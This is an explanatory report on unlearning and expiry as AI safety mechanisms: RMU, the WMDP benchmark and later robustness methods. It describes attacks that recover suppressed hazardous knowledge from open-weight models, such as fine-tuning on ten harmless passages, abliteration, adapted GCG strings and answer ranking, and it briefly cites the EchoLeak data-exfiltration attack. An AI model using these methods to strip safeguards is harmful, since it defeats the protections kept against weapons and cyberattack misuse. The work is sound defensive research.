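# Deliberate forgetting and expiry as safety mechanisms for AI systems

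## What AI systems can be made to forget, and what can be made to expire

Deliberate forgetting means removing something from an AI system so that the system can do less harm. Expiry schedules the removal in advance, so that a key, permission or stored record lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Both are common in computing, where administrators delete old records and let unused passwords lapse. Deletion can be harder in AI systems because the target may be a skill, which is not stored in a separate file.

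Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, faced this difficulty in the spring of 2026, when its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at breaking into software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find complex vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker in), but that Anthropic worried most about its ability to turn those flaws into working pieces of an attack and join them into complete attack chains. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in its own evaluations that the model was a step up over earlier ones. When testers directed it to attack and gave it network access, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Anthropic held back a general release and let certain customers use the model in a limited research preview.

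Limiting who may use a model is one option among several, and the others depend on what a model consists of.

### What a developer can take away

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. During training, the program predicts each next word of a text, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Over an enormous amount of text, these adjustments encode grammar, facts and skills, generally spread across many weights. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller set of data. It costs far less than the original training and can still add a skill or change how the model behaves.

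Anyone with a usable copy of a model's weights can run the model. Developers keep the weights of a hosted model on their own servers, where users send text and receive text back. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them at home and fine-tune them.

A developer with a dangerous model could alter the weights until the dangerous skill is gone. It could take away the means of running the weights, for example by encrypting the file and issuing a key that expires unless someone renews it. It could withdraw permission to use the model from some or all users while keeping the weights unchanged on its servers, as Anthropic did for most of the public. It could also delete what the system has stored, such as conversation logs, searchable documents, or the notes that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) keeps between tasks. Deleting these notes leaves the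 hacking skill intact, but a list of the flaws an agent found last week may be as useful to a thief as the skill itself.

A developer can restore permission in minutes, and can grant it to one customer while refusing another. Removing knowledge from the weights, however, takes it away from everyone who uses that copy of the model. If the knowledge is how to find software flaws, this includes the people who repair software, who need it as much as attackers do.

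### Unlearning, from privacy to safety

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge or no longer reflects chosen data. The name dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang published *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which was motivated mostly by privacy. One of their lab colleagues had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. News about the show kept arriving on the colleague's phone even after he deleted the search from his history, because the system still held data derived from it. Cao and Yang called the chain of data derived from a record its lineage, and wanted systems that could forget all of it. They were also concerned with security, because an attacker can damage a malware detector by slipping false samples into its training data, and the damage lasts until the detector forgets them.

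The obvious way to make a model forget data is to delete the data and retrain from the start. For Zozzle, a malware detector, retraining took over a day, and Cao and Yang reduced the time needed to under a second. Their method works for learning algorithms that use the training data only through a small number of sums. In the simplest case, an average, anyone who has kept the total and the count can remove one person's salary without looking at the others again. This doesn't work for large neural networks, because each training step adjusts weights that all the earlier examples have already changed, so there is no stored total from which to subtract one example.

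Privacy law sustained interest in whether AI systems can be made to forget. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post by cleverhans, points out that deep-learning models unintentionally memorise some of their training data. Whether the law applies to trained models is still disputed, but many researchers assumed that it did and based their working definitions of forgetting on that assumption.

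Take a training set D. The forget set F is the part whose influence is to go, and the retain set R is everything else. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition: unlearning succeeds when the resulting model is indistinguishable from a reference model, meaning one trained from scratch on R alone. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for instance), so two runs on the same data end in different weights, and the definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning requires the distribution after unlearning to equal the distribution after retraining on R. Approximate unlearning requires only that

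Dist(unlearned model, reference model) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some agreed measure of the distance between the two distributions, in weights or in behaviour, and τ is a tolerance fixed beforehand.

Retraining without the forget set meets the exact definition by construction. It also discards what the developer spent on the first training run, which usually makes it too expensive for the largest models. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the cheaper exact methods require the model to have been trained in a special way from the start, so developers can't apply them to an existing model that wasn't. They have to adjust the finished weights instead, in most cases without the kind of formal guarantee that a later section discusses.

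The crudest adjustment is gradient ascent: run the training procedure on the forget set with its sign reversed, so that every step makes the forget-set text less likely. Left to itself this wrecks the model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe the usual repair, which is to minimise two terms together,

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss,

where the retaining loss rises as performance on the retain set falls, and λ sets how much the developer cares. The retain set in this formula is rarely the real one. Storage, privacy or access often puts the full training data out of reach, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) is typical in using stand-ins: its approximate retain set combines texts on neighbouring subjects, such as harmless academic papers, with general text from Wikipedia. A skill that neither stand-in exercises has no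 protection, and the developer may not notice its loss.

Once models could write text, the aim of unlearning widened from undoing the effect of particular data to stopping particular outputs. In May 2024, an interim scientific report for the AI Seoul Summit recommended unlearning to help keep models from aiding people who make explosives, biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is much harder to define than erasing one person's records, because nobody can list the training documents that contain "hacking". Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model told to forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. Even with a plain fact, it is unclear whether a model made to forget "Paris is the capital of France" must also forget "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France". Yoon and colleagues would use the word unlearning only when there is a definite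 forget set, and other words for the rest. The wider usage has probably won, but the distinction matters in practice because a model that has only learned to refuse would pass a test that merely counts failures to answer.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose a model's training data included a doctor's private phone number, and the developer wants the model to forget it. After suppression, the model answers "I don't know" when someone asks for the number, but its weights still make those digits far more likely than any others, and a differently worded question may elicit them. After removal, the digits are no more likely than in a model that never trained on them. The model could still produce the number by accident, since it has seen many other phone numbers. Bogen and colleagues use the same example to warn that removing data does not guarantee anything about outputs.

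Most current unlearning methods seem to suppress knowledge rather than erase it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traced how individual neurons contribute to a model's answers and found that existing methods create new negative influences, which cancel the target knowledge at the output but leave it in place underneath. Further training could then bring it back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods in general work only at the point where the model turns its internal state into words. Methods differ, but the conjecture fits the evidence from relearning attacks, in which testers fine-tune an unlearned model on a little data to see how easily the lost ability returns.

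Whether suppression is enough depends on what access the attacker has. Ren and colleagues suggest that deletion under privacy law may require removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppression. Suppressing harmful knowledge is reasonable for a hosted model, since *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) rates suppression as adequate, under standard conditions, against an attacker who can only send prompts. It is a poor choice for a model whose weights may leave the developer's control.

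### Five threats

Misuse through a hosted service is technically the easiest case to address, because the attacker has only an account, and it is also the best documented. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, and the companies' own security analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Withdrawing permission works here if the developer can tell which accounts to close. Removing the knowledge from the model works without identifying those accounts, and even suppressing it makes misuse harder. Stopping the weights from running would also work, but for a developer that controls its own servers this amounts to closing the service.

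Developers have far fewer options when a model's weights are open, because users can alter them. A user can switch off any filter outside the model and fine-tune away the refusals inside it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, adds that nobody can recall such a model once it is released. Of the four kinds of deletion, only the removal of knowledge applies, and it has to happen before release and survive fine-tuning by someone who wants the knowledge back. A renewable key could in principle control released weights too, but a model that runs only with the developer's consent is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. This lack of options matters more each year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

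Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can do much the same things with them as someone who downloads an open model. Closing accounts doesn't stop the thief, who never contacts the developer's servers. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would help, but developers often keep it on purpose for trusted customers, and then the stolen copy has it too. Expiring keys look most attractive as a defense against this kind of theft. If the weights run only on hardware that needs a fresh key every week, the thief can use them for at most a week, assuming they cannot be copied in unencrypted form. Expiry shortens the exposure window, the time during which a stolen copy stays useful, even if nobody notices the theft.

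Credential theft is a more ordinary crime. A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access token, that proves permission to use a service, and agents hold many of them so they can read mail or update customer records. A thief can use a stolen credential to act in the victim's name without touching the model, so unlearning does not help. The remedy is to end the permission, either by letting it expire on schedule or by revoking it, which means cancelling it early and requires someone to notice the theft.

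Lastly, an agent's memory can leak data that may never have entered the model's weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists where information can survive in an agent system: document collections, search indexes, long-term memories, caches, the saved states of tools, and the logs of past actions. It cites EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted input made a working commercial system send data out through its connected applications. The natural defence is to delete the stored record, and cutting the agent's access to other applications limits what a leak can reach. But a deleted message may survive in a summary the agent wrote of it, leaving residue that someone can still recover, as in the *Jeopardy!* problem.

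### Deleting facts and deleting abilities

Even perfect removal might not be enough for safety. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue this by distinguishing knowledge from capability. Knowledge, in their sense, is fairly local, such as a fact, a recipe or a pattern shown by particular examples. A capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different subjects. Unlearning methods start from a corpus of examples, so they target knowledge, but the danger lies in the capability. A model that has lost every text on writing exploits still retains the elements of programming, and may be able to combine them into an exploit. Similarly, a model that has lost the instructions for a chemical synthesis may be able to work them out from ordinary chemistry.

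The developer could also delete the ingredients, but this would impair harmless uses. Bogen and colleagues observe that one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a school chemistry curriculum, so the developer would have to remove basic chemistry that many harmless uses need. Deletion can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues note that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes. Even after deletion, a user can paste the missing information into the prompt and let the model reason from it.

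Barez and colleagues conclude from this that unlearning suits privacy best, where the target is a specific record, and that it can be at most one part of a defence for controlling capabilities. The reasoning seems sound, but the paper reviews earlier work and reports no experiment of its own on how often, or how well, a model rebuilds a deleted skill. A fair objection is that some knowledge comes only from experiment, and a model cannot work out a laboratory result it has never seen by reasoning from textbooks. If so, deletion should hold up better in biology than in software, where an agent can try an attack, watch it fail and try again within seconds. Mythos Preview is a software case, and so a less favourable one for deletion. The skill that worried Anthropic most was joining separate pieces into a whole attack, and programmers need much of the knowledge behind those pieces to write secure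 code.

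## Removing hazardous knowledge after training: the RMU method

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model first needs a way to measure it. Until 2024, AI companies and governments mostly kept their tests for such knowledge private, partly because a public list of the most dangerous questions in virology could help an attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided a public set of questions that exclude the most dangerous material. It also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still ranks among the most widely used.

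### What the WMDP questions measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

The writers first listed the stages of an attack. The biology questions run from choosing a pathogen to building and testing it, and the chemistry questions from obtaining materials to using the finished weapon. The cybersecurity questions run from scouting a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. They concentrate on finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, because this is often the hardest stage for a human attacker.

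The questions are proxies because they ask about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Some cover precursors, such as research on making existing pathogens more transmissible. That research comes before the design of new pathogens, so a model that knows nothing about it probably lacks much of what the design requires. Other questions cover neighbouring topics or single components of a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed anything they considered sensitive. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Unlearning aimed at the public topics also lowered scores on the private questions, which is fairly good evidence that the proxy works in biology.

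According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a plan. Barez and colleagues describe this gap between knowledge and capability. Many biology questions also come from open-access papers that the models probably saw in training, so a right answer may reflect a memorised sentence. The inference from a low score also depends on the model answering as well as it can, a weakness that mattered later.

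### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU changes the model's weights so that the activations become useless when the text is hazardous and stay the same when it is not.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and picks one fairly early layer. It then draws a random direction u, a list of numbers with total length 1, and multiplies it by a large constant c. The result, c·u, stays fixed throughout training and serves as the target for all hazardous text on a subject. Write h(x) for the activations of the model in training on a text x, and h₀(x) for those of the frozen copy. RMU minimises

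forget loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set,

retain loss = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set,

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences and α sets how strongly the developer protects ordinary text.

A toy model with two activations shows the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). Suppose a hazardous sentence starts at (2, 1), giving a forget loss of 4² + 7² = 65. A harmless sentence starts at (1, −2), the same point as in the frozen copy, so its retain loss is 0. After some training, the hazardous sentence is at (6.8, 7.4), with a forget loss of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and the harmless one is at (1.5, −2), with a retain loss of 0.25. If α is 4, the total loss has fallen from 65 to 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. A cruder change to the weights might move the hazardous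 sentence exactly to (6, 8) but also move the harmless one to (3, 0). The forget loss would be 0, but the retain loss would be 8 and the total 32, so training favours the more selective change.

An early version of the paper called the method CUT. CUT gave the frozen model two prompts, one describing a novice in a field such as penetration testing and the other describing an expert, and used the difference between the resulting activations as its direction. RMU uses a random direction instead, so it doesn't need these prompts.

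For the forget set, Li and colleagues collected the biology papers on which the questions were based and passages on offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. They did not train on the questions themselves because they wanted the model to lose a whole subject from a limited sample of it. They used Wikipedia text as the retain set because training on harmless biology and computer science, the more obvious choice, restored some of the knowledge the model was meant to lose. The method adjusts only three layers. When tuning the early version, the team tried runs of between 10 and 1,000 batches of text, which take a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training.

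### The first results

RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the WMDP biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. Earlier unlearning methods did much worse. In a comparison with the CUT version, one of them reduced biology accuracy only to 59.5 percent but lowered MMLU accuracy by 13 points.

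The average loss is small, but the loss is large in the subjects closest to the target. With CUT, Zephyr's score on college biology hardly changed, but its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, about what guessing would give. A larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 84.0 to 46.0 percent in computer security. When the team tried the method on law as an exercise, the score in jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3 to 32.4 percent.

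Li and colleagues therefore proposed giving the public access to the unlearned model and reserving the original for approved virologists and security professionals. They expected unlearning to work better for biology than for cybersecurity, since a model can lose the history of weapons programmes without losing much knowledge that is useful in medicine. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would exceed the damage.

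The researchers also tested whether the knowledge was really gone. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to pick the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers took this as a sign that the method did more than mask the information. They also ran an automated attack called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model answer. The attack succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one data-centre chip.

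The same paper reported that further fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the cybersecurity score, and the revised version acknowledged that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it removes it. The team had designed RMU for hosted models, where the developer applies unlearning after any fine-tuning by a customer.

### Ten harmless passages

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the published RMU version of Zephyr against an attacker assumed to have the weights. They fine-tuned the model on ten passages from the retain set, which by definition excludes the hazardous material. Biology accuracy rose from 29.9 to 61.6 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the original model, and MMLU fell by less than two points. With 1,000 passages, biology accuracy recovered completely.

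This is strong evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. A model can't learn hundreds of answers about dangerous pathogens from ten passages of harmless text, so the fine-tuning must have restored access to something already there. Fine-tuning on hazardous text would have been weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the answers from that text.

Łucki and colleagues tested two other ways of protecting the same model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an unlearning method that treats the forget set as examples of what not to write. Direct preference optimization (DPO), used here as ordinary safety training, taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, in percent.

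| What the testers did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the questions normally | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Read answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuned on ten harmless passages | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelled the directions that the protection had added | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Put an optimized string before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
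| Disabled a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

RMU clearly beat refusal training when the testers read answers from intermediate layers, a test close to the probing that had encouraged RMU's inventors. Every other attack recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained one. GCG's earlier failure also looks less reassuring, because Łucki and colleagues found that the noise RMU injects disrupts the standard attack, and that the attack worked well once they adapted it. NPO was the most resistant of the three methods under nearly every attack, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points before any attack.

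These scores come from multiple-choice questions, which probably overstate what an attacker gains. After some of the attacks, the model picked the right option but could not hold a conversation. When it could converse, its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The fine-tuning result matters mainly for open-weight and stolen models, where fine-tuning on ten harmless passages could undo most of the protection.

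### Why the edit came off so easily

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared the activations of Zephyr before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations matched closely up to the chosen layer. From there, the RMU model's activations contained a large extra vector, in the same direction each time. This vector dominated the activations, and the later layers produced gibberish. When Arditi and Chughtai stopped the model from writing in that direction, it became coherent again and recovered much of its knowledge. Because the recovery was incomplete, RMU seems to make some deeper change as well, but their attempt to identify it was inconclusive. Łucki and colleagues later allowed for a different direction at each layer and recovered the full biology score.

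The toy model shows why this works. The hazardous sentence ended at (6.8, 7.4), which is its original position, (2, 1), plus 8 times u. Removing the component along u from either position leaves (0.8, −0.6). This loses half of the information in the toy model, which has only two numbers, but a real model has thousands of directions and can lose one with little effect.

RMU's loss requires only that the activations at one layer be wrong on hazardous text. The easiest way for training to achieve this is to build a kind of switch that detects a hazardous subject and adds noise, leaving the stored facts unchanged. The switch is a small change shared by all the hazardous text. Harmless biology probably activates it a little too, given how far the virology scores fell, so fine-tuning on harmless biology would weaken it and make all the blocked facts available together. To actually remove the facts,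 training would have to change each one wherever the model stores it, and an attacker would then have to supply them again.

Other unlearning methods share this problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers gradient-based methods up to mid-2026, concludes that unlearning hazardous knowledge requires producing a model that matches the retrained reference model, and that none of the methods it reviews does this. Some relearning is unavoidable, since even a model that never saw the hazardous text can be taught it. A fair test therefore compares how quickly an unlearned model relearns the material with how quickly such a model learns it. The models trained on filtered data, discussed in a later section, are useful partly because they allow this comparison.

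### Training against the worst change in the weights

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer could try to anticipate it during the unlearning itself. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, began with a version of Zephyr that had unlearned hazardous biology through NPO, and showed that a single pass over 20 to 60 forget-set examples could reverse the process. They then rewrote the unlearning problem as a contest between a developer, who chooses the weights θ, and an attacker, who adds a small change δ to them:

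minimise over θ: [ the largest forget loss(θ + δ) for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ] + λ × retain loss(θ).

The forget loss is low when the model has forgotten well, so the attacker wants to raise it. The number ρ limits how far the attacker can move the weights. Finding the worst δ exactly would be too slow, so the method estimates it by taking a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. It then uses the new position to work out how to adjust the original weights. This procedure is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers developed to help models perform well on unfamiliar data.

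To a first approximation, SAM replaces the forget loss with

forget loss + ρ × (steepness of the forget loss).

Suppose two unlearned models both have a forget loss of 1, but the loss rises with a slope of 10 around the first and 0.5 around the second. With ρ = 0.1, their adjusted losses are 2 and 1.05. Ordinary unlearning would not distinguish between them, but SAM steers training toward the second, because small changes to its weights have little effect on the loss. The estimate requires an extra calculation on the forget text at every step, which roughly doubles the compute for that half of the training. The total is still tiny compared with training a model from scratch.

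Fan and colleagues report that SAM consistently improved resistance to relearning on both WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and *Harry Potter* books. It also helped against prompts designed to get around the unlearning. Related techniques for flattening the loss, such as averaging the weights from successive training steps, helped too.

Later evidence is less favourable. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested SAM on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. It reduced relearning slightly in some cases and not in others, and often lowered the model's general ability. One possible reason is that SAM guards only against weight changes smaller than ρ, and an attacker who keeps fine-tuning can move the weights much further. TAR, a 2024 technique that also rehearses attacks during training, stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no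 effect on others, according to Łucki and colleagues.

### Distilling into a partly randomized copy

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes rebuilding part of the model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is a model that has gone through unlearning, and the student is a copy of it whose weights the developer has partly randomized. The randomization damages everything in the copy, including the knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. The developer then trains the copy to imitate the teacher until it works properly again.

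The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer contain the suppressed facts but still show ordinary skills, so the student can recover those skills. If the unlearning was incomplete and traces of a hazardous fact still affect the teacher's word probabilities, the student could presumably learn those too.

This approach takes far more computing than RMU or SAM, because the student has to relearn its general abilities as well as lose the hazardous ones. The amount depends on how heavily the developer randomizes the student. Light randomization needs only a short repair but leaves more of the old knowledge intact. Complete randomization removes all of it, but amounts to training a new model on the teacher's outputs and takes as much computing.

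### The minor components of representations

Xiao and colleagues looked for a more efficient remedy in the structure of the activations. When Llama-3.1-8B processes a large amount of hazardous text, its activations vary widely along a few directions and very little along the thousands of others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds these directions and ranks them by variance. The few with the most variance are the dominant components, and the rest are the minor components.

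When Xiao and colleagues applied several unlearning methods, most of the change fell on the dominant components. Fine-tuning then reversed much of it, often more than 90 percent along those directions, and much less along the minor ones. A simplified theory of training gives an approximate formula for the share of the change that an attacker recovers along component k after T steps:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−a × σₖ² × T),

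where σₖ² is the variance along that component and a is a constant. Suppose a × σₖ² × T has reached 3 for a dominant component, so that the attacker has recovered 95 percent of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance the exponent is 0.03 and the recovered share is 3 percent. By the formula alone, a patient attacker would eventually recover the minor components too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this fails in practice, because the minor components hold details particular to single texts, and these cancel out when the attacker trains on many texts together.

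Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components of each activation before computing the forget loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing what is left. This adds only modest computation, because the developer finds the dominant components once, with a fast approximate method, and subtracts 8 to 32 of them during training.

They tested this with Deeb and Roger's procedure, in which an attacker fine-tunes the model on most of the forgotten facts and the testers measure how well it recovers the others. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with RMU and two other methods. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of the network away from their original directions. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes from each weight update whatever is common to many texts. The table gives percent accuracy on the held-out WMDP questions before and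 after the attack.

| Method | Cybersecurity, before → after | Biology, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

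With the best combination, the biology score after the attack was barely above guessing, and MMLU had fallen only from 65.1 to 64.5 percent. RMU lowered the same model's MMLU score much further, to 52.8 percent in the cybersecurity run and 45.5 percent in the biology run, so the one-point drop first reported on Zephyr does not hold for every model.

However, MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding it to RMU alone made almost no difference. In cybersecurity, adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered the score after the attack by 18.6 points, and then adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack, which MCU cut from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but about half of that reduction came from a higher score before the attack.

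The evidence better supports the explanation in terms of dominant components. Subtracting 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones gave a cybersecurity score of 37.6 percent after the attack, no better than without MCU. MCU also reduced relearning on two other models of similar size, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

In biology, the result depended on how many components the developer subtracted. The score after the attack was 26.4 percent with eight components subtracted and 36.7 percent with two, which was seven points worse than without MCU. Before the attack, however, the score was lower with two components subtracted (20.3 percent) than with eight, so a developer who tested the model only at that stage would have picked the weaker version.

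## Testing whether a removed skill is gone: Reflection's 2026 experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with a procedure from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). It distinguishes suppression from removal by teaching the model some of the deleted facts and testing it on others, so a higher score can't come from relearning the answers.

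### Teaching some deleted facts and testing the rest

Suppose a developer has made a model forget the dates of 1,000 events. A tester fine-tunes the model on 800 of the dates and then asks about the other 200. The facts have to be independent, meaning nobody could work out one from the others. Knowing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, doesn't help anyone date an unrelated earthquake. If the model now gets the 200 dates right, they must still have been in its weights, because it can't have learned them from the 800. Fine-tuning on the 800 brings back the other 200 when the unlearning has hidden both groups in the same way.

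Deeb and Roger state the goal of removal formally. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so accuracy on the withheld facts serves as an estimate. High accuracy means that the information is still there, while accuracy near guessing suggests that it probably isn't.

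Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights. The facts came from a list of 20th-century events, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each case the testers fine-tuned on 628 questions and withheld 157. They tried RMU (which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text), gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Their measure was

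recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the withheld facts / accuracy of the original model on the same facts,

with both models first fine-tuned on the other facts. The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method, as long as the unlearning had cost no more than 5 percent of the accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep. This rate doesn't start from zero, because guessing alone gives 25 percent. If the original model scores 70 percent, a model with no knowledge at all has a recovery rate of 36 percent. Even so, 88 percent means that most of the knowledge had survived. It also survived much more destructive unlearning, so the need to protect other skills does not explain the failure.

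Deeb and Roger ran a control experiment to check that the fine-tuning could not produce the answers by itself. They invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned a model on some of them. The model scored at most 31.2 percent on the others, which it had never seen. They then taught a model all the birth years and used three methods to make it unlearn them. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. Facts a model learns in a short fine-tuning run are apparently easier to remove than facts from its original training, so tests that insert facts in order to delete them may make unlearning look better than it is.

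The 88 percent figure describes methods from 2024. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2026, plain RMU still did badly on the list of dated events. Accuracy on the withheld facts rose from 33.0 to 64.3 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for the original model. With their combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, accuracy rose only from 25.9 to 30.9 percent.

The procedure can't test whether a model has lost a skill, because teaching it most of a set of programming exercises also teaches it to do the rest, so skills need a different kind of experiment.

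### Three requirements at once

Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, tested the removal of both facts and skills in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They wanted an edit that a developer could make to a finished open-weight model after an evaluation found a dangerous capability. The edit had to remove the capability, withstand an attacker who has the weights, and leave neighbouring and unrelated skills intact.

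These requirements are only hard to meet together. Randomizing all the weights removes the capability permanently, but the model is then useless. Refusal training removes it from ordinary use at little cost to other skills, but a short fine-tuning run brings it back. Proud and Fram therefore combine the requirements in one condition:

damage to retained skills ≤ ε, and

highest score on the target skill, over all attacks within budget B and all question formats ≤ τ.

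Here ε and τ are limits that the developer sets in advance, and the scores must come from the model in the numerical format in which people will run it. Because the condition uses the highest score, the model fails if even one attack or question format succeeds. The condition includes a budget because an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch, so an edit can make recovery require a lot of computing power but can't rule it out.

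The attacks were fine-tuning and abliteration, which finds a direction in the model's activations that triggers refusals and removes it from the weights. The models had between 67 million and 8 billion weights, and Proud and Fram ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-8B. They chose harmless targets for removal, namely geography, film directors, and the programming language Perl. No method they tried met all three requirements.

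### Refusing a question and recognizing the answer

For the geography test, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain questions and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?"

A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, then proposed possible answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. The testers asked the defended models a yes-or-no question about each candidate and picked the one with the highest probability of "Yes" relative to "No". When the candidates included the true answer, this method picked it 90.8 percent of the time with no further training, compared with 96.2 percent for the undefended model.

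However, the true answer was not always on the list. Over all 159 questions, the defended models chose correctly 83.7 percent of the time, while the small model's own majority answer was right 85.2 percent of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the knowledge survived, but an attacker who already had the small model would have gained nothing from the defended one. The technique would be more useful where a weak model can list the possible answers but can't choose between them. Proud and Fram also note that they had looked at some of the facts while planning the experiment.

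RMU left a similar gap. Proud and Fram made 24 RMU edits to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. After the eight deepest edits, the models ranked the true completion of a sentence first only 47 to 60 percent of the time. When the testers instead ranked the candidates by the probability of "Yes", they found the right answer to every question. All 24 edits also damaged other skills more than the experiment allowed.

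In an experiment on film directors, after abliteration removed their refusals, five models named the right director in 0 to 46 percent of cases but ranked the right director first among four in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This comparison is weaker because the two tests used different questions and the researchers kept only attacks that left the ranking score above 90 percent.

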